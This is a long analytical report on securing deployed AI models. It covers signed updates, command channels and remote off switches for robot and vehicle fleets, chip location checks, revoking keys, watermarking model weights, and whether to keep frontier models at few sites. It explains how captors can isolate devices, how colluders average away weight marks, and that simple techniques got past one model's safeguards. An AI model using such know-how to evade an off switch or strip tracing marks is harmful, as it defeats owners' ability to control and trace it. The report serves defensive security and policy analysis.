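People usually object to slower updates because they leave known flaws open. RAND's list of attacks begins with exploiting flaws for which a fix already exists. Publishing a fix can make these attacks easier, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI models can do more and more of this work, so the time between a fix and the first attacks is probably shrinking.

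A short wait before updating, however, can avoid a malicious update that others discover quickly. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of axios, a software component with over 100 million downloads a week. The public registry removed them within three hours. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours before using new versions of such components, and one popular update tool now waits three days by default. If everyone waited, fewer people would be exposed early enough to notice a problem, so the benefit depends partly on researchers and automated scanners that examine new releases immediately.

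A simple comparison shows when waiting helps. Let $c$ be the yearly chance of a malicious update and $f$ the share of such updates that somebody catches during the wait. Let $n$ be the number of security fixes a year, $d$ the wait in days, and $r$ the daily chance that an attacker exploits a known flaw on a given device. While these chances are small, waiting lowers the risk to that device if

$$c f > n d r$$

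Suppose $c$ is 1%, half of malicious updates are discovered within three days, and there are twelve fixes a year. Waiting three days then helps only if $r$ is below about 1 in 7,200. A web server on the open internet may well face a higher risk than that, while a robot on a closed factory network probably doesn't. The owner of a large fleet may accept a somewhat higher risk to each device to avoid losing all of them at once, though a known flaw that every device shares could also cause that loss.

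A developer could release urgent fixes faster than other updates, but an attacker would then label a malicious update as urgent. The fast route therefore needs stricter checks of another kind, such as four signatures instead of three. The developer could also release small security repairs separately from new weights. A repair to the surrounding software may have to go out within hours, while a new model with better answers can usually wait for a week of staged testing.

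A device that refuses all updates is still at risk if its updater keeps running. In October 2026, the security firm Eye Security sent more than two million updates to disable an updater for Time4Popcorn, a version of the film-streaming program Popcorn Time. The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) explains that the updater could install unverified code with elevated privileges. A criminal with the same access could have used it to take over the computers. A developer that puts models on customers' devices has to guard the update channel for as long as those devices use it, even years after the product stops making money.

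## Command channels and remote off switches

A command channel carries instructions to the software already on a device, while an update channel changes that software. A delivery robot might receive new destinations every few minutes and new weights once a month.

Commands are harder to protect than updates because they have to arrive quickly. A developer can keep the signing key for updates offline and release each update in stages. But an order to stop a runaway robot has to arrive within seconds, so the key that authorises it must be on a connected machine, and the operator has no time to test the order on 1% of the fleet first. The operator can compensate by limiting what commands can do. If a robot's software rejects any command to exceed walking pace, someone who steals the operator's password can't make the robot go faster without also changing the software.

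### Credentials for one device or for all of them

Before a device acts on a command, the device or the operator's server should check who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may give this command to this device (authorisation). Each command should also include a counter or the time. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could record a genuine "unlock" message and send it again the next day.

Senders identify themselves with a credential, such as a key or a password. A fleet-wide credential works on every device, while a per-device credential works on only one. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reaching someone who can extract its credential. If all the robots share one credential, somebody will almost certainly extract it within the year and could then command all 10,000. If each robot has its own, the company can expect to lose control of about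 ten a year.

But the company's server can still command every robot. If an intruder has a 1% chance per year of taking over the server, the company can expect to lose another 100 robots a year, ten times as many as through extracted credentials. In the best-known public cases, the weak point was also more often on the operator's side than in the device.

### Modems, cars and household robots

The most damaging case was the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attacker entered the management network through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent legitimate management commands to many customers' modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, which knocked tens of thousands of them off the network. Viasat found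 no sign that the attacker had used the update process or altered the modems' software. US and EU officials believed the purpose was to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications, according to The Record.

A factory reset could fully restore the modems, but Viasat couldn't quickly restore them all with remote updates. By the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack affected only one section of the network, which another company ran for Viasat. Government customers on the same satellite, whom Viasat managed directly, kept their service, so dividing the command channel probably limited the damage.

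In March 2017 Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, found a series of flaws that gave him access to "Mothership", the server Tesla uses to communicate with its cars. He could then pose as any car in the fleet and send it commands, according to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*. From his home in North Carolina, he demonstrated this by moving a car in California. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days, and paid him $50,000.

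The feature Hughes used moves a car only a few dozen feet, so he couldn't have sent the cars across the country. Newer Teslas can do much more of the driving themselves, so a similar flaw could be far more dangerous today. In 2026 a Tesla vice-president, Lars Moravy, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever taken control of the company's vehicles and that outsiders couldn't reach the driving controls. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress 'no one has ever' taken control* disputes this, citing Hughes and a 2016 demonstration in which researchers controlled a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away. It adds that there is no evidence of anyone taking control maliciously, and that experts think Tesla's security has improved a lot.

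In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers didn't check which vacuums his credential entitled him to control, so they accepted the credential for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries, and he could see through their cameras (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI said it had found the flaw in January, and it sent out fixes on February 8 and 10. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* notes that the first fixes were incomplete. Keller, writing for the retailer Digitec, reports that DJI had closed the gap by February 11.

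In September 2025 two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed that four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid, relied on the same built-in encryption keys. An attacker nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over others within Bluetooth range without going through a server. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. After they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. IEEE Spectrum doesn't estimate how many robots were affected.

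A year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The flaws in the robot's firmware are harder to fix. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, but he tested only two, so it's unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse full of them.

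A flaw in a server can expose the whole fleet at once, but the operator can repair it for everyone at once, as Tesla did overnight. A flaw in the devices stays on each one until that device installs the fix, and an attacker who already controls a device may be able to block the installation.

### When contact is lost

A device may lose contact because it has entered a tunnel or because an adversary has cut the link, and it usually can't distinguish the two. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it should carry on, stop, or do something in between.

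The right response to a lost connection depends on the device. The KA-SAT attack cut Enercon's remote connection to 5,800 of its wind turbines in Germany, but they went on generating electricity automatically. That makes sense for a turbine with its own safety systems. A self-driving car shouldn't continue indefinitely without contact, but stopping dead on a motorway is dangerous, so it should find somewhere safe to pull over. If a military drone flies home whenever it loses its signal, an enemy can drive it away with a jammer.

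An operator can also send each device a signed permission to run that expires after a fixed time. A device that gets no new permission stops, so an adversary can't keep it running by isolating it. It is hard to choose how long the permission should last. Viasat needed several days to stabilise its network fully. If a fleet of robots had depended on that network for a new permission every 24 hours, many of them would have stopped. A 30-day permission would have kept them running, but it would also let a thief use a stolen robot for up to a month. One compromise is to have permissions for dangerous functions expire after a day and those for basic functions after a month.

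### Does an off switch make wide deployment safe?

A developer might argue that it can safely deploy a model on any number of devices as long as it can switch them off remotely. This argument has four premises:

1. The operator can reach the device.
2. The device obeys the command to stop.
3. Whoever has captured the device can't isolate it first.
4. Nobody hostile gains control of the switch.

If all four conditions hold, a captured or misbehaving device can do harm only until the operator notices and acts. How well they hold depends on where the copy is.

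| Copy | Can the operator reach it? | Will it obey? | Can a captor isolate it? | Can someone capture the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud server | Almost always | Yes, because the host can cut the power | Only with control of the building or its network | Yes, through an administrator's account |
| Car | Usually, but not in every garage or tunnel | If its software is intact | Yes, by blocking its signal | Yes, through the maker's server |
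| Drone | Often not near a front line | If its software is intact | Yes, and jamming can do so before capture | Yes, and an enemy could ground the fleet |
| Offline copy | No | No | It is already isolated | There is no working switch to capture |

The argument is strongest for the cloud server. Its power supply is separate from the model, so the operator can cut the power without relying on the model's software. A remote intruder also needs the network connection, so they can't disconnect the server without losing access to it. The argument doesn't apply to a government that seizes the building or a thief who has already copied the weights.

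For a car or a drone, the second and third premises are much weaker, because whoever captures the device can block its signal or try to change its software. Tamper-resistant hardware can make this harder. Some drones, such as the Russian ones that struck Zaporizhzhia in 2026, have no command channel, so nobody can call them off once they are in the air.

Nothing in an offline copy of the weights can carry out a command, so the off switch has to be in the program that runs the model. A thief can run the weights with a different program. An expiry date has the same weakness unless the weights stay encrypted inside hardware that enforces the date.

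The first three premises may also fail on different devices. If each holds for 95% of a fleet, independently of the others, the switch stops about 86% of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, about 1,400 devices would keep running. Stopping 86% would greatly reduce the harm from a takeover, but a thief who wants the weights needs only one of the remaining 1,400. The 86% average also overstates the protection against theft, because a device that an adversary has captured is much more likely to be isolated than one in a customer's kitchen.

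The fourth premise is different, because if it fails, the off switch itself becomes a danger. The attacker on KA-SAT in effect used Viasat's own commands as an off switch. Let $t$ be the yearly chance that an operator needs to stop its fleet, $s$ the share of the devices that would stop, and $H$ the harm avoided if all of them did. Let $k$ be the yearly chance that someone hostile uses the switch, and $D$ the harm from the whole fleet stopping. If the harm avoided is proportional to the number of devices stopped, the switch reduces the expected harm when

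$$tsH > kD$$

If $t$ and $k$ are both 1% and $s$ is 86%, then $H$ has to be at least 16% greater than $D$. A robot vacuum easily passes this test, because a stranger watching through its camera is much worse than a dirty floor. A country's ambulance fleet might not, because stopping every ambulance could kill people.

An operator can reduce $k$ by requiring several people to approve a fleet-wide stop, although this also delays a genuine one. It could let one person stop a single device but require more approvals to stop more devices. The stop should also be reversible. A stopped robot that still receives commands can be restarted without a technician's visit, unlike many of Viasat's modems. But an attacker could also send the restart command, so restarting a fleet should require at least as many approvals as stopping it.

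### Off switches and location checks in AI chips

A developer's commands can't reach a stolen copy that is kept offline, but the thief still needs chips to run it. If advanced chips had to report their location, or if someone could switch them off remotely, a thief might have trouble running a large model. American legislators have proposed location checks to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

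A location check can work by timing a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply after $t$ milliseconds, the chip can be at most

$$\frac{300t}{2} = 150t \text{ kilometres}$$

away, since the signal had to go there and back. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy. The check also depends on the secrecy of the key with which the chip signs its reply, and researchers have already shown that physical attacks can expose such keys in some processors.

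Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate version would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days, followed by stronger protections, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. That August, the House Rules Committee (2025) published an amendment that extended the deadline for location checks to a year.

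The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 was weaker. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version would accept periodic inspections instead of electronic checks and let the Commerce Department choose the method. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler could hide the evidence before the inspectors arrive. That seems right. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

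Nvidia argued in August 2025 that an off switch built into a chip would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law similarly thinks location checks could create vulnerabilities in the systems that rely on the chips, including those of American allies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

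Supporters have mostly responded to the claim that the checks won't work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. It also objects that trade associations want proof at a global scale before they will accept the deployment that could provide it. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated their timing-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

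Nvidia has since made the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and other data to check whether they are where they should be, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

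The security objection is much stronger against off switches than against location checks that only report. An attacker who took over an off switch could shut down thousands of chips at once, much as the KA-SAT attacker did with modems. An attacker who forged a location report could hide a smuggled chip or cast suspicion on a legitimate one, and an attacker who stole a list of locations would learn where a country keeps its computing power. Both attacks are serious, but neither would stop a data centre from working. However, if chips shut down automatically when they fail a location check, a forged result or a network failure could have the same effect as a command to switch off.

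As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though its final wording could still change.

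Faisal describes the agreed measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad, which is well short of an off switch. If the measure keeps the March version's deadline, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement. The March version also covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not apply to a thief who ran stolen weights on chips inside the United States.

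## What can be recalled after a loss

After a breach, the owner has to find out what the adversary took and whether anything can undo the loss. Revocability is how far an owner can take back the advantage that a loss gave someone else. A stolen password is highly revocable because the owner can change it, which makes the stolen one useless, but copied model weights are hardly revocable at all.

| What the adversary has | What the owner can do | What the adversary keeps |
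|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | Replace it | Anything it has already opened |
| A device | Reject its credential and leave it out of future updates | The device and everything readable on it |
| A signing key | Give every device a new public key | Control of any device that misses the change |
| A copy of the weights | Nothing | The whole model |

A stolen signing key takes effort to replace because the developer has to get a new public key to every device, while the thief can sign messages that look just as genuine. An offline root key, as in The Update Framework, lets devices identify the real replacement, but a robot stored offline in a warehouse will keep accepting the old key until somebody reconnects it. Wide deployment makes replacement slower, as the United States found when it had to change a worldwide GPS key after China obtained the EP-3.

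### CSS and the shared key

Film studios have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They have in effect tried to keep one secret inside millions of home disc players. Each player has to decrypt a film to show it, and the owner can take the player apart at leisure.

The Content Scramble System, or CSS, protected DVDs. In 1999, programmers obtained a key left exposed in one software player, and a program called DeCSS soon let anyone decrypt a DVD. CSS keys were also only 40 bits long, so a computer could search all 1.1 trillion or so possibilities.

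The studios had no good response. Jin and Lotspiech (2007) explain in *Renewable Traitor Tracing* that CSS could not revoke individual users because players shared keys. Shutting out the pirates would also have shut out innocent customers.

### How AACS shut out a single player

Eight companies, including Disney, Sony and Microsoft, founded the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) in 2004 to protect HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs. AACS allowed each player to have its own set of keys, so the licensing body could revoke one player without disabling others of the same model.

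All copies of a disc are the same, and no server checks who may watch it, so each copy has to open for every valid player and stay closed to every revoked one. Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. The obvious solution is to encrypt the film once and store its key on the disc, encrypted separately for each valid player. For a billion players, at 16 bytes per entry, the list would take up 16 gigabytes of a 25-gigabyte disc.

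A tree of keys makes the list much shorter. Put about a billion players ($2^{30}$) along the bottom of a tree that splits in two at each of 30 levels, and give every point in the tree its own key. Each player stores the 31 keys on the line from its own position to the top. At first the disc needs only one entry, encrypted with the top key, which every player has. To revoke one player, the licensing body stops using the 31 keys that player knows. It uses the keys for the 30 branches that split off from the player's line instead, and together those branches contain everybody else. The list is then 30 entries long, or 480 bytes. Revoking $r$ players out of $N$ takes at most about

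$$r \log_2 \frac{N}{r}$$

entries, which for a thousand revoked players is roughly 20,000 entries, or 320 kilobytes. AACS used a more compact version of this idea.

### Finding the traitor

The licensing body can revoke a player only if it knows which one the pirates are using. A pirate who publishes a player's keys reveals which player they came from. *AACS*, from a series by Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a more careful pirate who keeps the keys private and runs a website that unlocks discs on request.

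Traitor tracing can identify the source of such a leak. The licensing body sends the website a fake disc header that only half of all players could open. Whether the website can open it shows which half its keys came from. Each further test halves the suspects, so about 30 tests would pick out one player among a billion. A pirate with keys from several players can slow this down by refusing some requests or answering at random. Simply limiting who may use the website is "surprisingly effective", according to Princeton CITP.

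Pirates can also publish the decrypted film, which normally looks the same whichever player it came from. Jin and Lotspiech describe how AACS put small variations on the disc to help trace these copies. In their example, a film has 15 short scenes with 16 variants each, and a player can decrypt only one variant of each scene. The variants combine into 256 versions of the film and add 450 seconds of video, just within the studios' limit of 10% of the disc.

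One pirated film reduces a billion suspects to about four million, because each version goes to one player in 256. The licensing body reassigns versions for each film, so two players that match on one film seldom match on the next. Four films are enough to identify a player if its owner works alone. Pirates who mix scenes from several players are harder to trace, and Jin and Lotspiech call it "inherently difficult" to defend against such collusion within the limits on disc space.

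Identifying a pirate does not stop the piracy. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu write in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* that tracing is "of little use" without a way to revoke the keys involved. AACS could revoke keys, which was a real advance over CSS.

### Why AACS still leaked

The pirates kept finding new keys. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, reported that the studios had used four generations of keys, changing them every ninety days, and that popular tools could still decrypt every disc. The early attackers were individuals who swapped notes online. Later a company in Antigua, Slysoft, sold polished decryption software, partly to people whose legally bought discs would not play on their legally bought equipment.

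As Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* points out, the value of revocation depends on how quickly the next leak comes. Suppose the studios change keys every $T$ days and the pirates need $b$ days to find each new one. A disc that goes on sale just after a change is safe for $b$ days, and one that goes on sale after the pirates have caught up is never safe. If releases are evenly spread, the average disc is safe for

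$$\frac{b^2}{2T}$$

days. With keys that change every 90 days and pirates who need 30, that is five days.

Revocation also did not protect discs people already owned. Their encryption was fixed at the factory, so a revoked player could still open them. A decrypted copy of a film doesn't need a key. In 2007, lawyers demanded that websites take down one 16-byte AACS key, which prompted many more people to post it.

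### What carries over to model weights

Locking pirates out of future discs helped the studios because the studios kept releasing films. AI developers keep releasing models, so the same technique could help them manage a fleet. A developer could send every robot the same encrypted file of new weights, with a short list of keys that excludes any robot known to have been captured. The captor would have only the old model.

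This wouldn't take the old model away, though. Weights in readable form, like a decrypted film, will run on any suitable machine without the developer's permission, even if the original software had an off switch. The developer can revoke weights only while they stay inside hardware that enforces the revocation.

### Marking each copy

Tracing carries over better, because a developer can make tiny changes to the weights it gives each customer and use them to identify whose copy leaked.

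One way to mark a copy of a model is to add a faint pattern to randomly chosen weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, used a 128-bit mark to record when and where a copy was made, for example in which data centre. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second. They could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

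*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a more elaborate mark for models built from partly separate experts, in which a router chooses the experts that handle each piece of text. When the owner enters a secret phrase, the router in a marked copy chooses unusual experts, and the owner can read the customer's code from those choices. The standard code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, so 64 ready-made components are enough to make about 4.3 billion codes. For the two models timed in the paper, training the components took one or two hours on a single GPU, and marking each new copy then took a few seconds.

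Tests of the scheme covered OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Moonlight, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. With access to the weights, the owner identified the right customer every time, even with 10,000 customers. An owner who suspects that an online service is running a leaked model may be able to see only the service's answers. When tested under that limit, the owner recovered 234 of 240 codes in full. Unmarked models produced no false matches.

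The marks also survived changes to the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the owner could still read at least 98% of the symbols. Removing a quarter of the experts in the marked layers reduced this to 69–77% when the owner relied on the model's choice of experts, but the owner could still read the whole code by inspecting the weights directly.

Liu and colleagues call the effect of marking on the models' usefulness negligible, which slightly understates it. The marked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

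Here too, several customers can collude by averaging their copies to blur the marks. The table gives the largest colluding group in which the owner could always identify at least one member.

| Components available for the code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 64 (standard) | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The developer can learn from an averaged model only how common each symbol was among the colluders. With more customers, more groups could have produced the same mixture, and the developer has to give up tracing the leak rather than risk accusing the wrong people. Wide deployment therefore makes leaks harder to trace unless the developer enlarges the code as it adds customers, and it also makes them more likely.

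Other schemes have had mixed results. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased an earlier mark, Chain&Hash, and that merging the marked model with another quickly erased both Chain&Hash and a second older mark. KinGuard's own mark survived merging almost every time. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived compression, and most of them survived fine-tuning. In both cases, the inventors chose the tests their own mark passed. The evidence would be more convincing if outsiders with a strong reason to remove the marks had tried and failed.

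Liu and colleagues also assume that the leaker lacks the resources to train a comparable model or distill one at large scale, and that the original unmarked weights stay secret. These assumptions seem reasonable for a dishonest customer but less so for a state. A thief who takes the developer's original weights gets a copy without any customer's mark.

### What a mark is good for

A mark helps to establish blame. After a leak like Miqu, the developer could use it to quickly identify which customer's copy was leaked, then cancel the contract, sue, or fix whatever went wrong. Customers who know this have a reason to guard their copies and supervise their staff.

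The deterrent works only if the developer eventually sees the leaked model. This is likely when someone posts the weights online or sells a service based on them. If an intelligence agency runs them on its own machines, the developer may never have anything to examine. A mark also identifies only which copy leaked, so if a thief steals the weights from a careful customer, the mark will identify the customer's copy but not the thief.

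Marking also makes updates harder to verify. If every customer's file is different, the developer can no longer publish one fingerprint per release in a public log for everyone to check. The developer has to log a separate fingerprint for each copy, and customers have more trouble telling a harmless mark from a malicious change made only to their copy.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

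The owner cannot recall a stolen model, but it loses most of its commercial value once anyone can download an equally good one.

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, most of which use its own index of AI ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI measured hacking ability separately, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

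| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The latest figure compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. A thief who took Fable 5.1's weights a month after its release would have had about five weeks before anyone could download an equally good model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so stealing an unreleased model could give a thief a longer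 lead.

### Why the danger can last longer

A model's commercial value depends on what rival models offer, but the harm it can do depends more on its targets. If a model can break into a hospital's network, the release of a better model doesn't make the hospital safer. The danger falls when the hospital fixes its weaknesses, which may take years.

The gap also seems to be wider for some dangerous abilities than for general ones. By the estimates above, open models matched a closed model's general ability after about three months but took six or seven to match its hacking ability. In the months between, a stolen model could be no better than open models in general ability and still give a criminal hacking ability that no open model had. The comparison is rough because Barry's estimate is for an earlier open model, GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap.

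When open models catch up, the thief loses an exclusive advantage, but everyone else gains the ability too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. By then, neither GLM-5.3 nor Claude Mythos Preview was the best model on the market.

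Anthropic had used those five months to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders get no such head start when a model is stolen, because the thief can use it from the first day, possibly before the developer knows about the theft.

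## Whether capable AI should be kept in few places

Defenders had five months with Mythos Preview before an open model matched it, and a thief with a copy of the weights could have ended that head start on the first day. Some researchers therefore want the most capable models kept in a handful of heavily guarded buildings. Their case has three premises:

1. Strong protection is expensive at every site, so a developer can afford it at only a few.
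2. Nobody can recall copied weights, so the owner has to prevent the first theft.
3. Inspectors can check a few sites thoroughly, but not hundreds of sites or millions of devices.

This argument is about how many sites run a model, not how many people use it. Servers in one hall can answer people all over the world, and a developer can run a model in dozens of places but let only a few trusted customers use it.

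A hypothetical budget shows how much the first premise can matter. With $400 million a year for security, a developer could spend $200 million at each of two sites or $8 million at each of fifty. If the yearly chance of theft is then 0.5% at each of the two sites and 2% at each of the fifty, the chance of at least one theft a year is about 1% with two sites and 64% with fifty, as long as the sites share no flaw.

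### Inspecting a few data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) make the fullest case for the third premise. They ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Such an agreement might forbid using a model to make weapons, or require certain safeguards whenever the model runs. Inspectors would then have to know about every running copy and confirm that each had the safeguards.

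Scher and Thiergart consider several ways to find all the copies. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but the chips may not be secure enough. It could run a small, essential part of every calculation in a monitored building, but this works only if nobody else can reproduce that part. Governments could restrict what nearly all AI chips may run. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to six years to develop and would probably be infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware. They thought the most promising approach was "securing and centralizing a model's weights to a small number of monitored locations", which they estimated in November 2024 would take one to five years.

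Some of the inspection is simple. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could interview staff in private and protect whistleblowers. They could also limit the bandwidth of connections out of the building, so that text answers get through but the much heavier traffic needed to train a model jointly with other sites does not. This limit would also slow down anyone trying to steal the model's weights.

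It takes about five people to keep one post staffed day and night. An agency with 200 inspectors could staff eight such posts at each of five sites. With fifty sites, it would have four people at each, too few for even one post.

The weak point is the country that hosts the data centre. If its government can secretly copy the weights, the model can run elsewhere while inspectors keep watching the declared building. Scher and Thiergart recognise this and suggest that countries cooperate on securing the site. A government would then have to let a rival's experts examine how it protects some of its most valuable technology, which seems harder than any technical part of the proposal.

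### A richer target

If only two buildings hold a model, spies know where to concentrate their efforts. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised a related objection when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, arguing that the incentives to steal its weights "just went up significantly". Someone who can't buy access to a model has more reason to steal it. Gekker and colleagues write that the few private laboratories at the frontier face threats from states that "exceed what any single company can address alone".

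For theft, the extra attention from attackers would have to be extreme to cancel the advantage of having fewer sites. If fifty sites each have a 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 39%. Two sites would reach the same chance only if each had a 22% risk, so concentration would have to make theft from each site 22 times as likely, despite the extra money spent on guarding it.

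Governments can also help protect a few sites in ways that would be impractical for many. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues interviewed ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. They ranked partnerships between governments and laboratories sixth. Such partnerships could pay for security measures that no company can justify commercially.

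The objection is much stronger for sabotage and seizure. A thief needs access to only one site, but someone who wants to put a model out of service has to stop every site, which is feasible when there are only two. Encrypted backups elsewhere would preserve the weights, but not the chips needed to run them. A government could also seize both sites if they were on its territory. Putting them in different countries would prevent this, but it would also put a copy within reach of two governments instead of one.

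A developer can make outages less disruptive without running fifty sites. To survive the loss of any one of $N$ equal sites, it needs spare computing power equal to $1/(N-1)$ of what its users need.

| Sites | Spare computing power needed | Yearly chance of theft at 0.5% per site |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% |

Going from two sites to five removes three quarters of the cost of spare capacity and adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, while going from ten to fifty saves little and adds 17 points. The table assumes that the developer can protect every additional site as well as the first two, which favors larger numbers of sites.

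### The order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the order as a blanket ban in practice, because a company could hardly sort so many users by nationality at short notice.

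The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and was unavailable a minute later. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could not have done this if those people had held the weights.

The episode supports the premise about recall, but it also illustrates what critics of concentration fear. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. The Council on Foreign Relations notes other explanations, including a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access without the White House's permission. If Anthropic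 was right about the evidence, hundreds of millions of people lost a service for very little gain in safety.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so most users had an alternative.

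More sites would not have prevented this outage, because an order to the developer affects every building whose servers the developer controls, while a power failure or fire affects only one. Only customers with their own copies and the ability to keep running them could have carried on.

### Who decides

Keeping the weights in a few places gives whoever controls those places a great deal of power, and in 2026 critics in the United States worried mostly about the president having it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

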